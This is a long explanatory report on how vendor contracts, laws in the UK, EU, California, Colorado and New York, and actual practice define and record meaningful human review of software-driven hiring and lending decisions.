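# Human review of automated decisions in hiring and lending: what contracts say, what happens, and how to record it

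## How software and people share a hiring or lending decision

Many employers and lenders now leave the first sorting of applicants to software. The software may compare a CV with a job description, or use a credit history to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. It then ranks, approves or rejects applicants based on the result. Vendors usually describe the software as an aid and say that a person makes the decision. This claim is commonly called "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part before the decision takes effect. The term can apply to a reviewer who reads the whole file or to one who rejects two hundred people with one click.

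Four parties have a stake in a hiring or lending decision that involves software. The vendor supplies the software. The buyer, which some laws call the "deployer", is the employer or lender that uses it on applicants. The applicant wants the job or the loan. The regulator enforces the rules. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) polices the use of personal data, and in the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules against discrimination in credit.

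### A job application

Employers use these tools mostly for jobs that attract many applicants, or for first jobs, where CVs contain little information. The ICO's *Key findings*, from an inquiry into automated recruitment, describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. At three minutes each, one recruiter would need 500 hours to read them all.

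An application form may include knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The employer decides in advance which answers disqualify an applicant, and the software applies the rule as soon as the form is submitted. Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications*, a guide to one recruiting product, describes rules that reject an applicant whose answer equals, contains or resembles a given text. The employer can also delay the rejection email by some business days. SAP's *Creating Rejection Screening Questions* describes a similar delay, in which the system marks the applicant as rejected immediately and sends the notice later. An applicant who hears back after a week may well wrongly assume that someone was considering the application during that time. A person could act only when writing the rule or after the rejection, by searching the archive for automatic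 rejections and reading them. Ashby provides a filter for that search, but employers don't have to use it.

Applicants who get past the form receive a fit score, which is a number, grade or colour that rates how well they match the job. In the Talent Matching tool from Greenhouse, another vendor of recruiting software, the recruiter lists and weights the skills that matter. The software then looks for those skills, or similar terms, in the CV and sorts the applicant into one of four categories from "Strong match" to "Limited match". A fifth label, "Needs manual review", covers CVs that the software could not process and applicants who opted out of AI scoring. Workday's *HiredScore Grades* (2023) describes grades from A to D, and SAP's *Introducing Winston Match* describes scores from one to four stars. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) describes a grade that also draws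 on the employer's hiring practices. Dayforce hides this grade for residents of New York City because of the law there.

People influence the results at this stage, since a recruiter who changes the weights changes the score of everyone still waiting for review. But the change applies to the whole pool, and nobody has yet looked at a particular applicant.

In some products, the software can also reject applicants based on their score. Kula's *Knockout questions* distinguishes automatic rejection by question, by AI score and by fraud detector, each with its own settings. An employer that turns these on lets the software reject applicants without human review. More often, the software uses the score only to order a list of applicants. Greenhouse groups applicants by category, then by application date within each category. Workday suggests putting the best grades at the top.

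A person can do the most for an individual applicant at the recruiter's screen, where that list appears. The recruiter can open a name, read the CV beside an explanation of the score, correct the score if the software misread something, and then advance or reject the applicant. The recruiter can also select many applicants in the same Greenhouse table and reject them together. The job may close before anyone looks at some of the applicants low on the list. Oracle's *Automatically Rejecting Candidate Submissions When Requisitions are Filled and/or Canceled* describes a setting that rejects everyone who remains once the employer has filled or cancelled the post.

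### A loan application

Federal rules set out much of the process for loan decisions in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending, Regulation B implements it, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* is the official explanation of what a lender must tell an applicant.

The lender first collects the information it normally considers, typically the applicant's own statements and a credit bureau report. Once it has everything, the application counts as complete and the lender has 30 days to answer. If the applicant has left something out, an employee can ask for it, or the lender may refuse the application as incomplete.

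Some facts lead to refusal whatever else is in the file. The CFPB's examples are a bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender, and an applicant who is a minor. These automatic-denial factors work like knockout questions in hiring. A credit model then scores the application. Commonly, the lender approves applications with high scores and refuses those with low scores. Between them is what the CFPB calls a "gray band", where an underwriter, an employee who assesses whether a loan is sound, reviews the record and decides. Other lenders have a person examine applications that have already passed the score, or have the person review them before scoring. A lender that uses the score alone can decide without anyone looking at the file.

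Nearly all mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures must go through *TOTAL Scorecard*, a scoring algorithm that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) developed. It has two possible results. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions, and "Refer" means that an underwriter must review the file. Neither result is a refusal, and HUD forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan on the score alone.

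A lender that refuses credit must send a notice that gives its main reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must reflect how the decision was made. If the application was refused because of its score, they must come from the factors in the score. If it passed the score but an underwriter refused it, they must come from what the underwriter actually reviewed. For a refusal in the gray band, they must come from both. An accurate notice therefore gives a credit applicant some indication of who decided, which a job applicant seldom gets. Either applicant can still ask for another review, but that is reconsideration of a decision already made.

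### Who holds which data

The vendor has the model and usually runs the system that logs what happens to each application. When Ashby's software rejects someone, the entry on that person's profile names "Ashby Bot". Kula's entry gives the rule that triggered the rejection. Greenhouse can keep a history of the weights, including who changed them and when, if the employer has that feature enabled. In lending, Stripe's *Report credit decisions and manage AANs* requires platforms that lend through Stripe to record each application with it, followed by the decision within 30 days and the reasons for any refusal.

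The buyer has the application files, its own rules and training material, and access to at least part of those logs. How long it must keep them depends on whether it is hiring or lending. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a US lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months. A lender that decides mechanically, using only the items typed into its system, may keep just those items. Greenhouse leaves the employer's lawyers to determine whether to keep scores and overrides, and for how long.

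Applicants see little beyond their own application and the letter they receive. The ICO found that most of the privacy information employers gave candidates was too general to explain how the tools used their data.

A regulator usually relies on the evidence it requests. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the same inquiry, the office contacted 37 employers in 2025 and received privacy notices, risk assessments and records of data processing, and some employers demonstrated their tools. The *Introduction* does not list logs of which files the hiring managers had opened. Much of the ICO's evidence was therefore the employers' own account.

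### Three descriptions of one review

The same review can have three descriptions, which may not agree. One is in the contract and accompanying product documents. Greenhouse states that Talent Matching "does not automatically advance or reject candidates" and that recruiters and hiring managers remain responsible for all hiring decisions. This describes what the software does, and it would remain true even if no recruiter read a CV.

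The buyer's written policy describes what staff are supposed to do. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* leaves the employer to decide what the policy says, including how to ensure human oversight, when recruiters may override a score and what they must write down when they do. Greenhouse also offers sample wording for a notice in which the employer promises applicants that its staff "review all output" of the tool and that a person makes the final decision on every application. That promise goes much further than the vendor's statement about its own product.

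The system's records can be used to reconstruct how a decision was made. Suppose a recruiter selects 200 applicants labeled "Limited match" and rejects them all together. The contract's description of the process would be accurate, because a person rejected them. The notice to applicants would be false unless glancing down a column of labels counts as review. The records would show 200 rejections under one name in the same minute and, if the system logs when files are opened, no opened files. A recruiter can open a file without reading it, so the records can't prove that a review took place, but unlike the contract and the notice, they are produced by the decision itself.

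A gap between required and actual review is plausible. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager whose training requires a review of every score, but who concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Saving work is much of the reason to buy the software, and Workday's *AI Recruiting Software* advertises a 70% decrease in manual recruiter reviews.

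### Why the difference matters

The legal duties that apply depend partly on which description is accurate. Under UK data protection law, a decision is "solely automated" if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and the ICO includes the rejections of "red" candidates in this category. Since February 2026, employers can make such decisions on almost any lawful basis if they apply safeguards, including the applicant's right to contest the decision and have a person intervene. Most of the 37 employers thought these provisions probably did not cover them, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them were likely to be making decisions by software. Employers who did not see their decisions as automated had not set up the specific safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. The same kind of mistake makes a US lender's notice of refusal wrong if the notice gives an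 underwriter's reasons for a decision that was determined by the score.

A contract clause saying that the buyer makes every decision also suggests that the buyer is liable when something goes wrong. The rule is explicit for FHA loans. When HUD regulated the scorecard in 2003, it affirmed that approved lenders remain "solely responsible for the underwriting decision". Liability is less settled in hiring, where rejected applicants have sued the software vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*.

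Lawsuits also give outsiders access to the records. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data and answer questions under oath. A rejected applicant who has only a two-line email can use discovery to request the scores, settings and logs. By then, the buyer or the vendor may have deleted some of these records in the ordinary course of business.

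Many of these suits are based on disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A minimum score that screens out far more older applicants than younger ones could qualify, unless the employer can justify it. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

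That same CFPB rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over the change on October 29. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under federal housing law and sometimes under state law. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the lenders' trade body has asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule.

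Finally, the difference determines whether anyone catches an error. Workday warns that applicants graded C or D may be a great fit, such as an engineer with a lower degree and fewer years of experience than the job requires, but more relevant experience. A recruiter finds this out only by opening the file. If the software rates an applicant too highly, the interview will probably reveal the mistake, but an applicant rated too low does not get an interview. Similarly, a bad loan eventually shows up as a default, while a wrongly refused loan leaves no repayment record. The refused borrower can at least check the lender's reasons against the facts.

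## What makes a human review meaningful

A person can take part in an automated decision before it takes effect or review it after the applicant objects, and the two kinds of review have different legal roles. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that in UK law human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and that data protection law can also require it. The special rules on automated decisions don't apply to an employer whose recruiter properly considers every application before rejecting anyone. They do apply if software rejects people unaided, and the employer must then have a person look at the decision again when an applicant asks.

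The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), calls review before the decision "human involvement" and review on request afterwards "human intervention". The reviewer needs much the same authority, training and access to data for both. For human intervention, the reviewer should also consider any evidence the applicant sends. The buyer must act on the request within a month, or within three months if it is complex.

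If software alone refuses a loan, the refusal is a solely automated decision, even if the lender has an excellent process for reviewing appeals. That process also helps only the people who appeal, and a two-line job rejection gives an applicant little information for deciding whether to do so.

### Definitions that depend on what the person did

Under article 22A of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced this test, which has applied in full since February 5, 2026. It covers decisions with a legal or "similarly significant" effect. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something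 about a person. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval but without a new Act, make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the same draft, gives the details. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement in the decision.

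In the ICO's example of meaningful human review, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. This review is easy because a manager can check a list of arrival times in a minute. A fit score that combines dozens of features of a CV is much harder to check, which is presumably why the Act singles out profiling.

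This guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on September 30 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On November 13, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. A buyer can treat the draft as good evidence of how the regulator reads the law, but the draft could change.

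Article 22 of the European Union's GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978. According to the paper, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "solely" in 2017 to mean that human involvement had to be meaningful, "not a token review", for a decision to fall outside the article. The article therefore still applies when a reviewer approves every score without thought.

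The authorities also read article 22 as a prohibition. A buyer may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the applicant explicitly consents. The UK has loosened this rule. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An EU buyer therefore faces a greater legal risk than a British one if its human review is found not to be meaningful.

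A lender may also have a person make the final decision but rely almost entirely on another company's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case on December 7, 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that produced the score, to explain it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the phrase Rijo quotes. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also reasoned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's step counted, because the bureau, which knew how the score worked, would owe them no explanation, and the bank could not give one.

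So what happened to people with low scores settled the matter, even though the bank made a separate decision. The same reasoning might apply to a fit score if employers reject nearly everyone who gets a poor one. That is less certain because SCHUFA calculated its scores on its own account, while a recruiting vendor usually processes applications on the employer's behalf.

California states its test in the most practical terms. Its privacy regulator finalized rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have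 the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If all three conditions are met, the technology falls outside the definition, and the business has no duty under the rules to notify applicants or let them opt out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds in *A view from DC* that many systems may also fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses.

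### Definitions that depend on how much the output counted

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in fields that include employment and lending. It replaced a state law that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the biggest structural change was replacing duties of care and risk assessments for "high-risk" systems with required notices to applicants.

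The new statute covers technology that a buyer uses to "materially influence" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Human involvement is not an exemption, so if the software's ranking played a real part in the result, the statute applies even when a recruiter read the CV with great care. The statute does not cover a tool that only summarizes or organizes information for a person to review, as long as the tool produces no score, ranking or other inference that influences the outcome.

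It is hard to prove whether a score influenced a particular decision, and Colorado's attorney general has been writing rules about it. The August 11 draft invited comments on two competing tests, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. A revised draft followed on October 6. Crenshaw (2026) describes the revised draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants it narrowed. By this account, the draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The buyer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. The state took testimony on October 26, when the privacy group EPIC pressed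 for stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the end of the year as the deadline for adopting the final rules.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test a tool for bias, and must notify candidates, if the tool's output is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, that phrase applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment. The law sets no standard for the human reviewer, and an employer that gives the score and the recruiter's rating equal weight is not covered even if the recruiter rates candidates carelessly.

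Colorado would treat that employer differently. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a sample notice for an employer that weighs an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores, which implies that this employer owes the rejected candidate a notice.

A buyer cannot avoid the EU AI Act's requirements by adding human review. The Act classifies software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, with some exceptions, none of which cover profiling. The vendor must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence), and disregarding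 or reversing its output. The buyer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for hiring and credit systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The elements side by side

Four of these laws describe the human reviewer as well as the software. Colorado's column is easy to misread because its statute uses "meaningful human review" only for the reconsideration that an applicant can request after a refusal.

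| | UK GDPR, as the ICO's draft reads it | California rules | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect, for every applicant | While making the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request | While the system is in use |
| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override | Can disregard or reverse the output |
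| Competence | Understands logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Can interpret and use the output | Has training for the review | Has competence and training, knows of automation bias |
| Information | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Primary evidence, plus the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | The system's capacities and limits |
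| Effect | Must be able to influence the outcome | Analysis must be able to change the decision | Must not default to the output | No test for individual decisions |

The laws agree most closely on the reviewer's authority. This is also the easiest element for a buyer to satisfy on paper, because a line in a job description is enough. The August draft of Colorado's rules also requires the buyer to protect reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did.

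A real review depends on the information the reviewer considers, whereas in a nominal one a person approves the software's output without considering the case. Colorado has the strictest wording, "primary evidence", which seems to mean the CV or the bank statement itself. A recruiter who reads only the software's explanation of its own score has not seen any primary evidence. California's "any other information that is relevant" is almost as strict, though a buyer has some room to argue about what is relevant. Under the ICO's wording, a buyer might say that the relevant data are whatever the software used, so a reviewer could follow the rule without ever learning what the software missed.

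None of the four texts sets a minimum time per file. A recruiter with full authority, good training and access to every document could still have only eight seconds for each applicant. An investigator would have to argue that nobody can consider the evidence in that time, which is sensible but not stated in any of the texts.

A review's effect on the outcome is the hardest element to define. The ICO's draft refers to ensuring "actual impact on the outcome", which makes more sense as a requirement that the review could have changed the outcome. It cannot mean that a review counts only if it changes something, because the manager in the lateness example might agree with every flag. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output is closer to the real concern, but it describes a state of mind that someone has to infer from records.

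### Colorado's review on request

A Colorado applicant who suffers an adverse outcome can request a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The factors in the August draft include the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the marginal cost of the review and the buyer's capacity. The buyer has the burden of showing that a review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. Its examples of such a need concern housing, and it does not specify whether a job or a loan qualifies. The answer may determine whether the right has much practical effect when an employer rejects thousands of applicants.

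If a review goes ahead, the buyer must answer within 45 days, say what kind of review took place, and give reasons specific to the evidence. Automated decision-making software may not assist with the review. The reviewer first works out which kind of review could change the result. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer can have it corrected and run again. If it worked as designed but lacked an important fact, the reviewer should look at the applicant's evidence.

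One example in the draft appears to conflict with the statute. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, the software rejects the application, and the shopper requests a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, without looking at the underlying evidence. The statute defines meaningful human review as one in which the reviewer "considers relevant, available primary evidence" and does not default to the output. Checking that the software applied its threshold correctly is useful quality control, and it may be all that anyone would pay for in the case of a store card, but it is difficult to see how it meets that definition.

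The Chamber of Commerce makes the opposite objection, that the draft is too prescriptive. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but the statutory definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output, and have enough information to understand how the software produced it.

### Four hard cases

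If a recruiter opens only the top-ranked files, reads 40 out of 1,000 carefully, and lets the rest lapse, the review is probably meaningful for those 40 people under the UK and California tests, but the other 960 got no review. The ICO's criteria apply to each person separately, so careful work on one application cannot count towards another. The California test is not met for the 960 either, because nobody analyzed any information about them beyond their rank. New York's law also applies to them, since the ranking alone screened them out. Colorado's statute covers even the 40, because the ranking determined whose applications were read. The recruiter may be conscientious and may honestly say that a person reads the applications, even though the applicants who most needed a review did not get one.

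A manager who sets a cutoff but never sees an applicant is harder to classify under the ICO's draft. The draft says that designing a system is not human involvement, so the manager does not count as a reviewer. But it also says that software applying a simple rule set by a person may not be making a decision at all, as when a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The answer depends on whether the software evaluates the applicant. A rule that rejects anyone without the right to work resembles the shop's rule. A rule that rejects anyone with a fit score below 60 does not, because the software produces each applicant's score, even though the manager chose the cutoff. Rules such as "at least five years' relevant experience" fall in between, because the software has to judge from a CV which experience is relevant.

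Colorado may end up treating this manager more leniently. According to Crenshaw, a "consistently applied" hard cutoff is a ground for rebutting the presumption of material influence under the October draft, and the Chamber wants the final rules to exclude threshold and "if-then" tools altogether. Such an exemption makes sense for a rule about work permits. If it extends to cutoffs on a score that the software itself generates, an employer could avoid the statute by setting a cutoff and applying it consistently, without a person reviewing any applicant.

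A lender has to classify referred applications, approvals without a referral and refusals without a referral separately, because an underwriter who sees only referred loans has no part in the other decisions. Refusals without a referral are solely automated under UK and EU law. Approvals without a referral are also solely automated under UK law, because Article 22A covers any decision with a legal effect, while the parallel provision for the police in the same Act is limited to adverse effects. Colorado gives a right to review only after an adverse outcome, which includes an approval on terms bad enough to limit the applicant's access to credit.

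In Colorado, the referral itself may also matter, because the statute excludes "administrative routing" that does not materially influence eligibility. A referral looks like routing if the underwriter starts afresh and does not know why the file arrived. But the software has probably influenced the result if the underwriter sees a risk score at the top of the page or knows that referred files are the doubtful ones.

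The last case is a reviewer who reads every file and always agrees with the software. The UK and California tests don't require disagreement. The reviewer may always agree because the software is very good, because the cases are very easy, or because the reviewer has stopped thinking. The August draft in Colorado reasonably treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but it gives no guidance on what agreement shows. The October draft would presume material influence in all of these cases and leave the buyer to prove that the reviewer reached each conclusion independently. In the EU, a lender's record of following a bureau's score nearly every time is the sort of fact that counted in SCHUFA. An agreement rate of 100% does not prove that a review was nominal, but it is a good reason to ask for other evidence, such as notes that the reviewer wrote before seeing the score.

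### What a narrow definition rewards

If a law applies only to decisions made without a person, an employer or lender can avoid it by adding one. The time this takes depends on what the law counts as human involvement. A recruiter who spends three minutes reading each of 10,000 applications needs 500 hours, while one who clicks "reject" after five seconds needs about 14. If the click is enough, the employer avoids the notices, the right to contest and any audit with less than two working days of someone's time. The applicants are no better off, and may be worse off because they lose the right to have someone look again.

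For the intelligence services, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity counts even if nobody uses it. If the same wording applied to hiring, a recruiter who could have opened a file but rejected 200 people in one click would have taken those decisions out of the automated category. The test for employers and lenders is stricter because human involvement must be "meaningful", which is why so much depends on guidance that the regulator has yet to finalize.

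California and the ICO try to close the gap by raising the standard for the reviewer, so that only a review that takes time and effort earns the exemption. This works if someone checks that reviewers meet the standard, but the buyer decides that for itself. If it decides they do, it sends no notice, so the applicant has no reason to suspect there is anything to challenge. New York's weighting test has the same weakness and is easier to satisfy, since the employer sets the weights.

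Colorado's approach leaves buyers little to gain from a nominal review, because involving a person does not end their duties. The Chamber of Commerce thinks this goes too far. Crenshaw argues that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software gets no credit for it, and that the presumption therefore undermines "the value of, and incentive to conduct, human review". This objection has some merit, since an employer that has to send the notice anyway may wonder why it should pay for 500 hours of reading. But Crenshaw overstates the presumption's effect. A buyer whose reviewer worked independently can rebut it, but only if the reviewer left some record of the work at the time.

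The statute's main gap is that it does not require human review before the decision. A Colorado employer could let its software reject everyone below a certain rank, send accurate notices, and assign a trained person to review the cases of the few who write back. The employer would comply with the rules on review even though no person had read most of the applications.

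## What vendor contracts say about human review

Hirevue sells video interviews and assessments, and Eightfold scores how well candidates match a job. Like many recruiting vendors, they publish their standard terms. Under both Hirevue's *Master Services Agreement* (2025) and Eightfold's *Master Subscription Agreement* (2025), a signed order form overrides any conflicting standard terms, so a customer may have negotiated something different from the published version.

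Vendors publish five kinds of statement about human review. They say that they don't make decisions, that the buyer promises to review, that the terms forbid certain uses, that the buyer can switch off or ignore the software, or that a person reviews every case.

### The vendor's account of its own part

In their agreement with Hirevue, customers acknowledge that the company "does not participate in the interview, evaluation, rating, selection, or hiring of candidates". Yet its software produces ratings. Hirevue (2026) says in a statement on its AI that every candidate gets a report with their assessment scores, and the agreement lists scoring data and outputs among the things Hirevue owns. The disclaimer makes sense if it refers to Hirevue's staff, who don't choose anyone. But it would be just as accurate if the employer's staff never looked at a candidate, and neither side has to prove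 that they did.

Under SmartRecruiters' *Artificial Intelligence Addendum* (2025), the customer agrees that the company's products "do not independently evaluate, score, or rank candidates". The addendum covers Winston Match, which SAP describes as giving candidates one to four stars. The word "independently" may be there because the employer sets the criteria, but in that sense hardly any product scores candidates independently. The customer also agrees that the products are not automated employment decision tools under New York City's Local Law 144. The contract can't settle that, because the city's test depends on how much weight the employer gives the output.

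Workday makes its clearest denials of automated decision-making outside its contracts. *Trust by Design*, a Workday blog post that responds in part to *Mobley v. Workday*, states that the company's AI makes no hiring decisions and does not reject anyone automatically. The post later states only that the AI "is not designed to automatically reject candidates", which leaves open whether a customer might set it up to do so. *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, a Workday product datasheet, lists "Automate employment decisions" among the things the tool does not do.

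Workday publishes a subscription agreement for customers who buy through a reseller. Its section on customer obligations covers consents, data quality and acceptable use, but does not mention reviewing applicants. Workday warrants that the service will match the feature descriptions in its documentation. If it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is to terminate the service.

### What the buyer promises

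The buyer's promises range from almost nothing to something close to real review. Hirevue requires the least. Its customer must keep users informed that the product is "not intended to be the sole or exclusive basis" for evaluating or selecting anyone, and one slide in a training session would be enough. Employ, another recruiting software company, says in its *AI Terms of Service* (2025) that the customer "remains fully responsible for reviewing the Output", which in context seems to mean that the customer bears the risk of not reviewing. Eightfold's customer accepts sole responsibility for its employment decisions and agrees to train users on the risks of relying too much on AI. The buyer can easily document this training, but it doesn't prevent a recruiter from rejecting a page of names without reading them.

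Greenhouse's wording is closer to the legal tests. Its *AI Terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for "sufficient human oversight". The *Real Talent Terms* (2026), which cover Talent Matching, require the customer to "ensure meaningful human involvement in AI-assisted hiring decisions", including qualified staff who can prevent over-reliance and review a case on request. Neither document defines "sufficient" or "meaningful". An employer whose managers interview every finalist could sincerely believe it complies, even if nobody read the applications the software ranked last.

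Viventium's *AI, Automated Decision Technology, and Employment Compliance* (2026), which also covers the affiliated recruiting company Apploi, is much more demanding. The customer's staff must "independently review relevant information", exercise judgment and have authority to reject or change the output. They must consider the information behind a score, not just the score or rank, where that information is reasonably available. These requirements are close to California's test for human involvement. A buyer that followed the clause for every applicant would be doing meaningful human review.

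However, the customer doesn't have to show Viventium that it did so. Viventium states that it has "no duty to monitor" how customers use the product. The customer must keep the records it needs to show that it complies with the law, including records of human review, but the terms set no schedule for inspecting them. Greenhouse's customers must keep "records of AI system usage", which don't have to include who opened which file.

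Applicants can't enforce the promise either. Hirevue and Eightfold both exclude rights for third parties, and Viventium adds that nothing in its terms gives an applicant "any right or remedy". Only the vendor can enforce it, and the vendor has little commercial reason to pursue a paying customer for reading too few CVs. Viventium can also change the promise without negotiation by posting new AI terms and treating continued use as acceptance.

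### Uses that the terms forbid

The most common restriction is on decisions based on the software alone. Viventium's customers may not use an output as the "sole basis" for an employment decision unless the product documentation supports that use and the customer has established that it is lawful. This exception does not apply to scores from AI voice interviews.

An employer can easily comply with a ban on using a score as the sole basis for a decision without involving a human reviewer. Suppose its system automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60 and lives more than 50 miles away. The score is not the sole basis because distance also counts, but no person takes part. Viventium's separate oversight clause would cover this case, while a contract with only the ban might not. SmartRecruiters describes its products as not intended to be the "sole or primary basis" for a decision. A "primary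 basis" standard is harder to get around, but the sentence describes an intention and doesn't clearly forbid anything.

Eightfold's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits breaking employment and discrimination law, sending spam and reverse engineering the product. Its list of prohibited uses does not include making hiring decisions based on the match score alone. Eightfold can cut off a customer, but it reserves "the right, but not the obligation" to monitor use, so it does not promise to detect violations.

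Greenhouse's customers acknowledge that Talent Matching "is not intended for use for any high-risk purposes" listed in the EU AI Act, and the company's general AI terms forbid high-risk use. But that list includes evaluating job candidates, which is what Talent Matching is for. An EU employer that uses the tool as advertised may therefore breach its contract, unless an exception in the Act applies. Greenhouse seems to anticipate the problem, because the terms commit both sides to cooperate in good faith if regulators classify such tools as high-risk.

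Another clause in the same terms bars customers from using "Real Talent", the whole package, as a factor in establishing eligibility for employment. Taken literally, this would forbid a recruiter from considering a match category. But the clause appears in the section on identity checks and refers to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on companies that compile reports about consumers, so Greenhouse probably meant only to stop customers from using identity checks as background reports.

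### Claims that a person reviews every case

micro1, which sells an AI recruiter, is one of the few vendors that say outright that every applicant gets a review: "All transcripts and recordings are reviewed before candidates are advanced or rejected." This claim can be checked, and micro1 says it logs all reviewers' decisions in an audit trail. But it does not specify who does the reviewing. micro1 says on the same page that clients control the score thresholds, their own rejection criteria and how long to keep the review logs, and can configure their "preferred oversight model". If a client chose a model with less review, micro1's claim would be wrong for that client's applicants.

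Other statements sound similar but commit the vendor to less. Workday advertises, "We put humans at the helm of all decisions", and Greenhouse describes Talent Matching as operating "with humans always in control". A person can control a process without looking at every applicant. Hirevue says in a guide for employers that the employer "always makes the final call" and also sets the score thresholds and the pass/fail criteria. An employer could therefore make the final call by setting a pass mark before anyone applies and then rejecting everyone who scores below it.

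An undated Hirevue help page is more informative than these slogans. It advises customers what to do when the software has too little data to score an interview, and one piece of advice begins "For customers that review videos (most)". This implies some customers did not review the videos. Hirevue doesn't say how many, and the practice may have changed since.

### Lending vendors that advertise automation

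In consumer lending, a vendor may treat the lack of human involvement as a selling point. Upstart runs a marketplace where more than 100 banks and credit unions use its AI models to make loans. Upstart (2026) reported in its February results announcement that more than 90% of loans were "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart".

The figure covers only applicants who received loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 300 receive loans, and 276 of those loans are fully automated. The published share would be 92% whether an underwriter read all 700 of the other applications or none. The phrase "by Upstart" also leaves open whether someone at the bank intervened. The figure therefore can't show how many refused applicants had a human review, though neither gap makes it misleading as a measure of speed.

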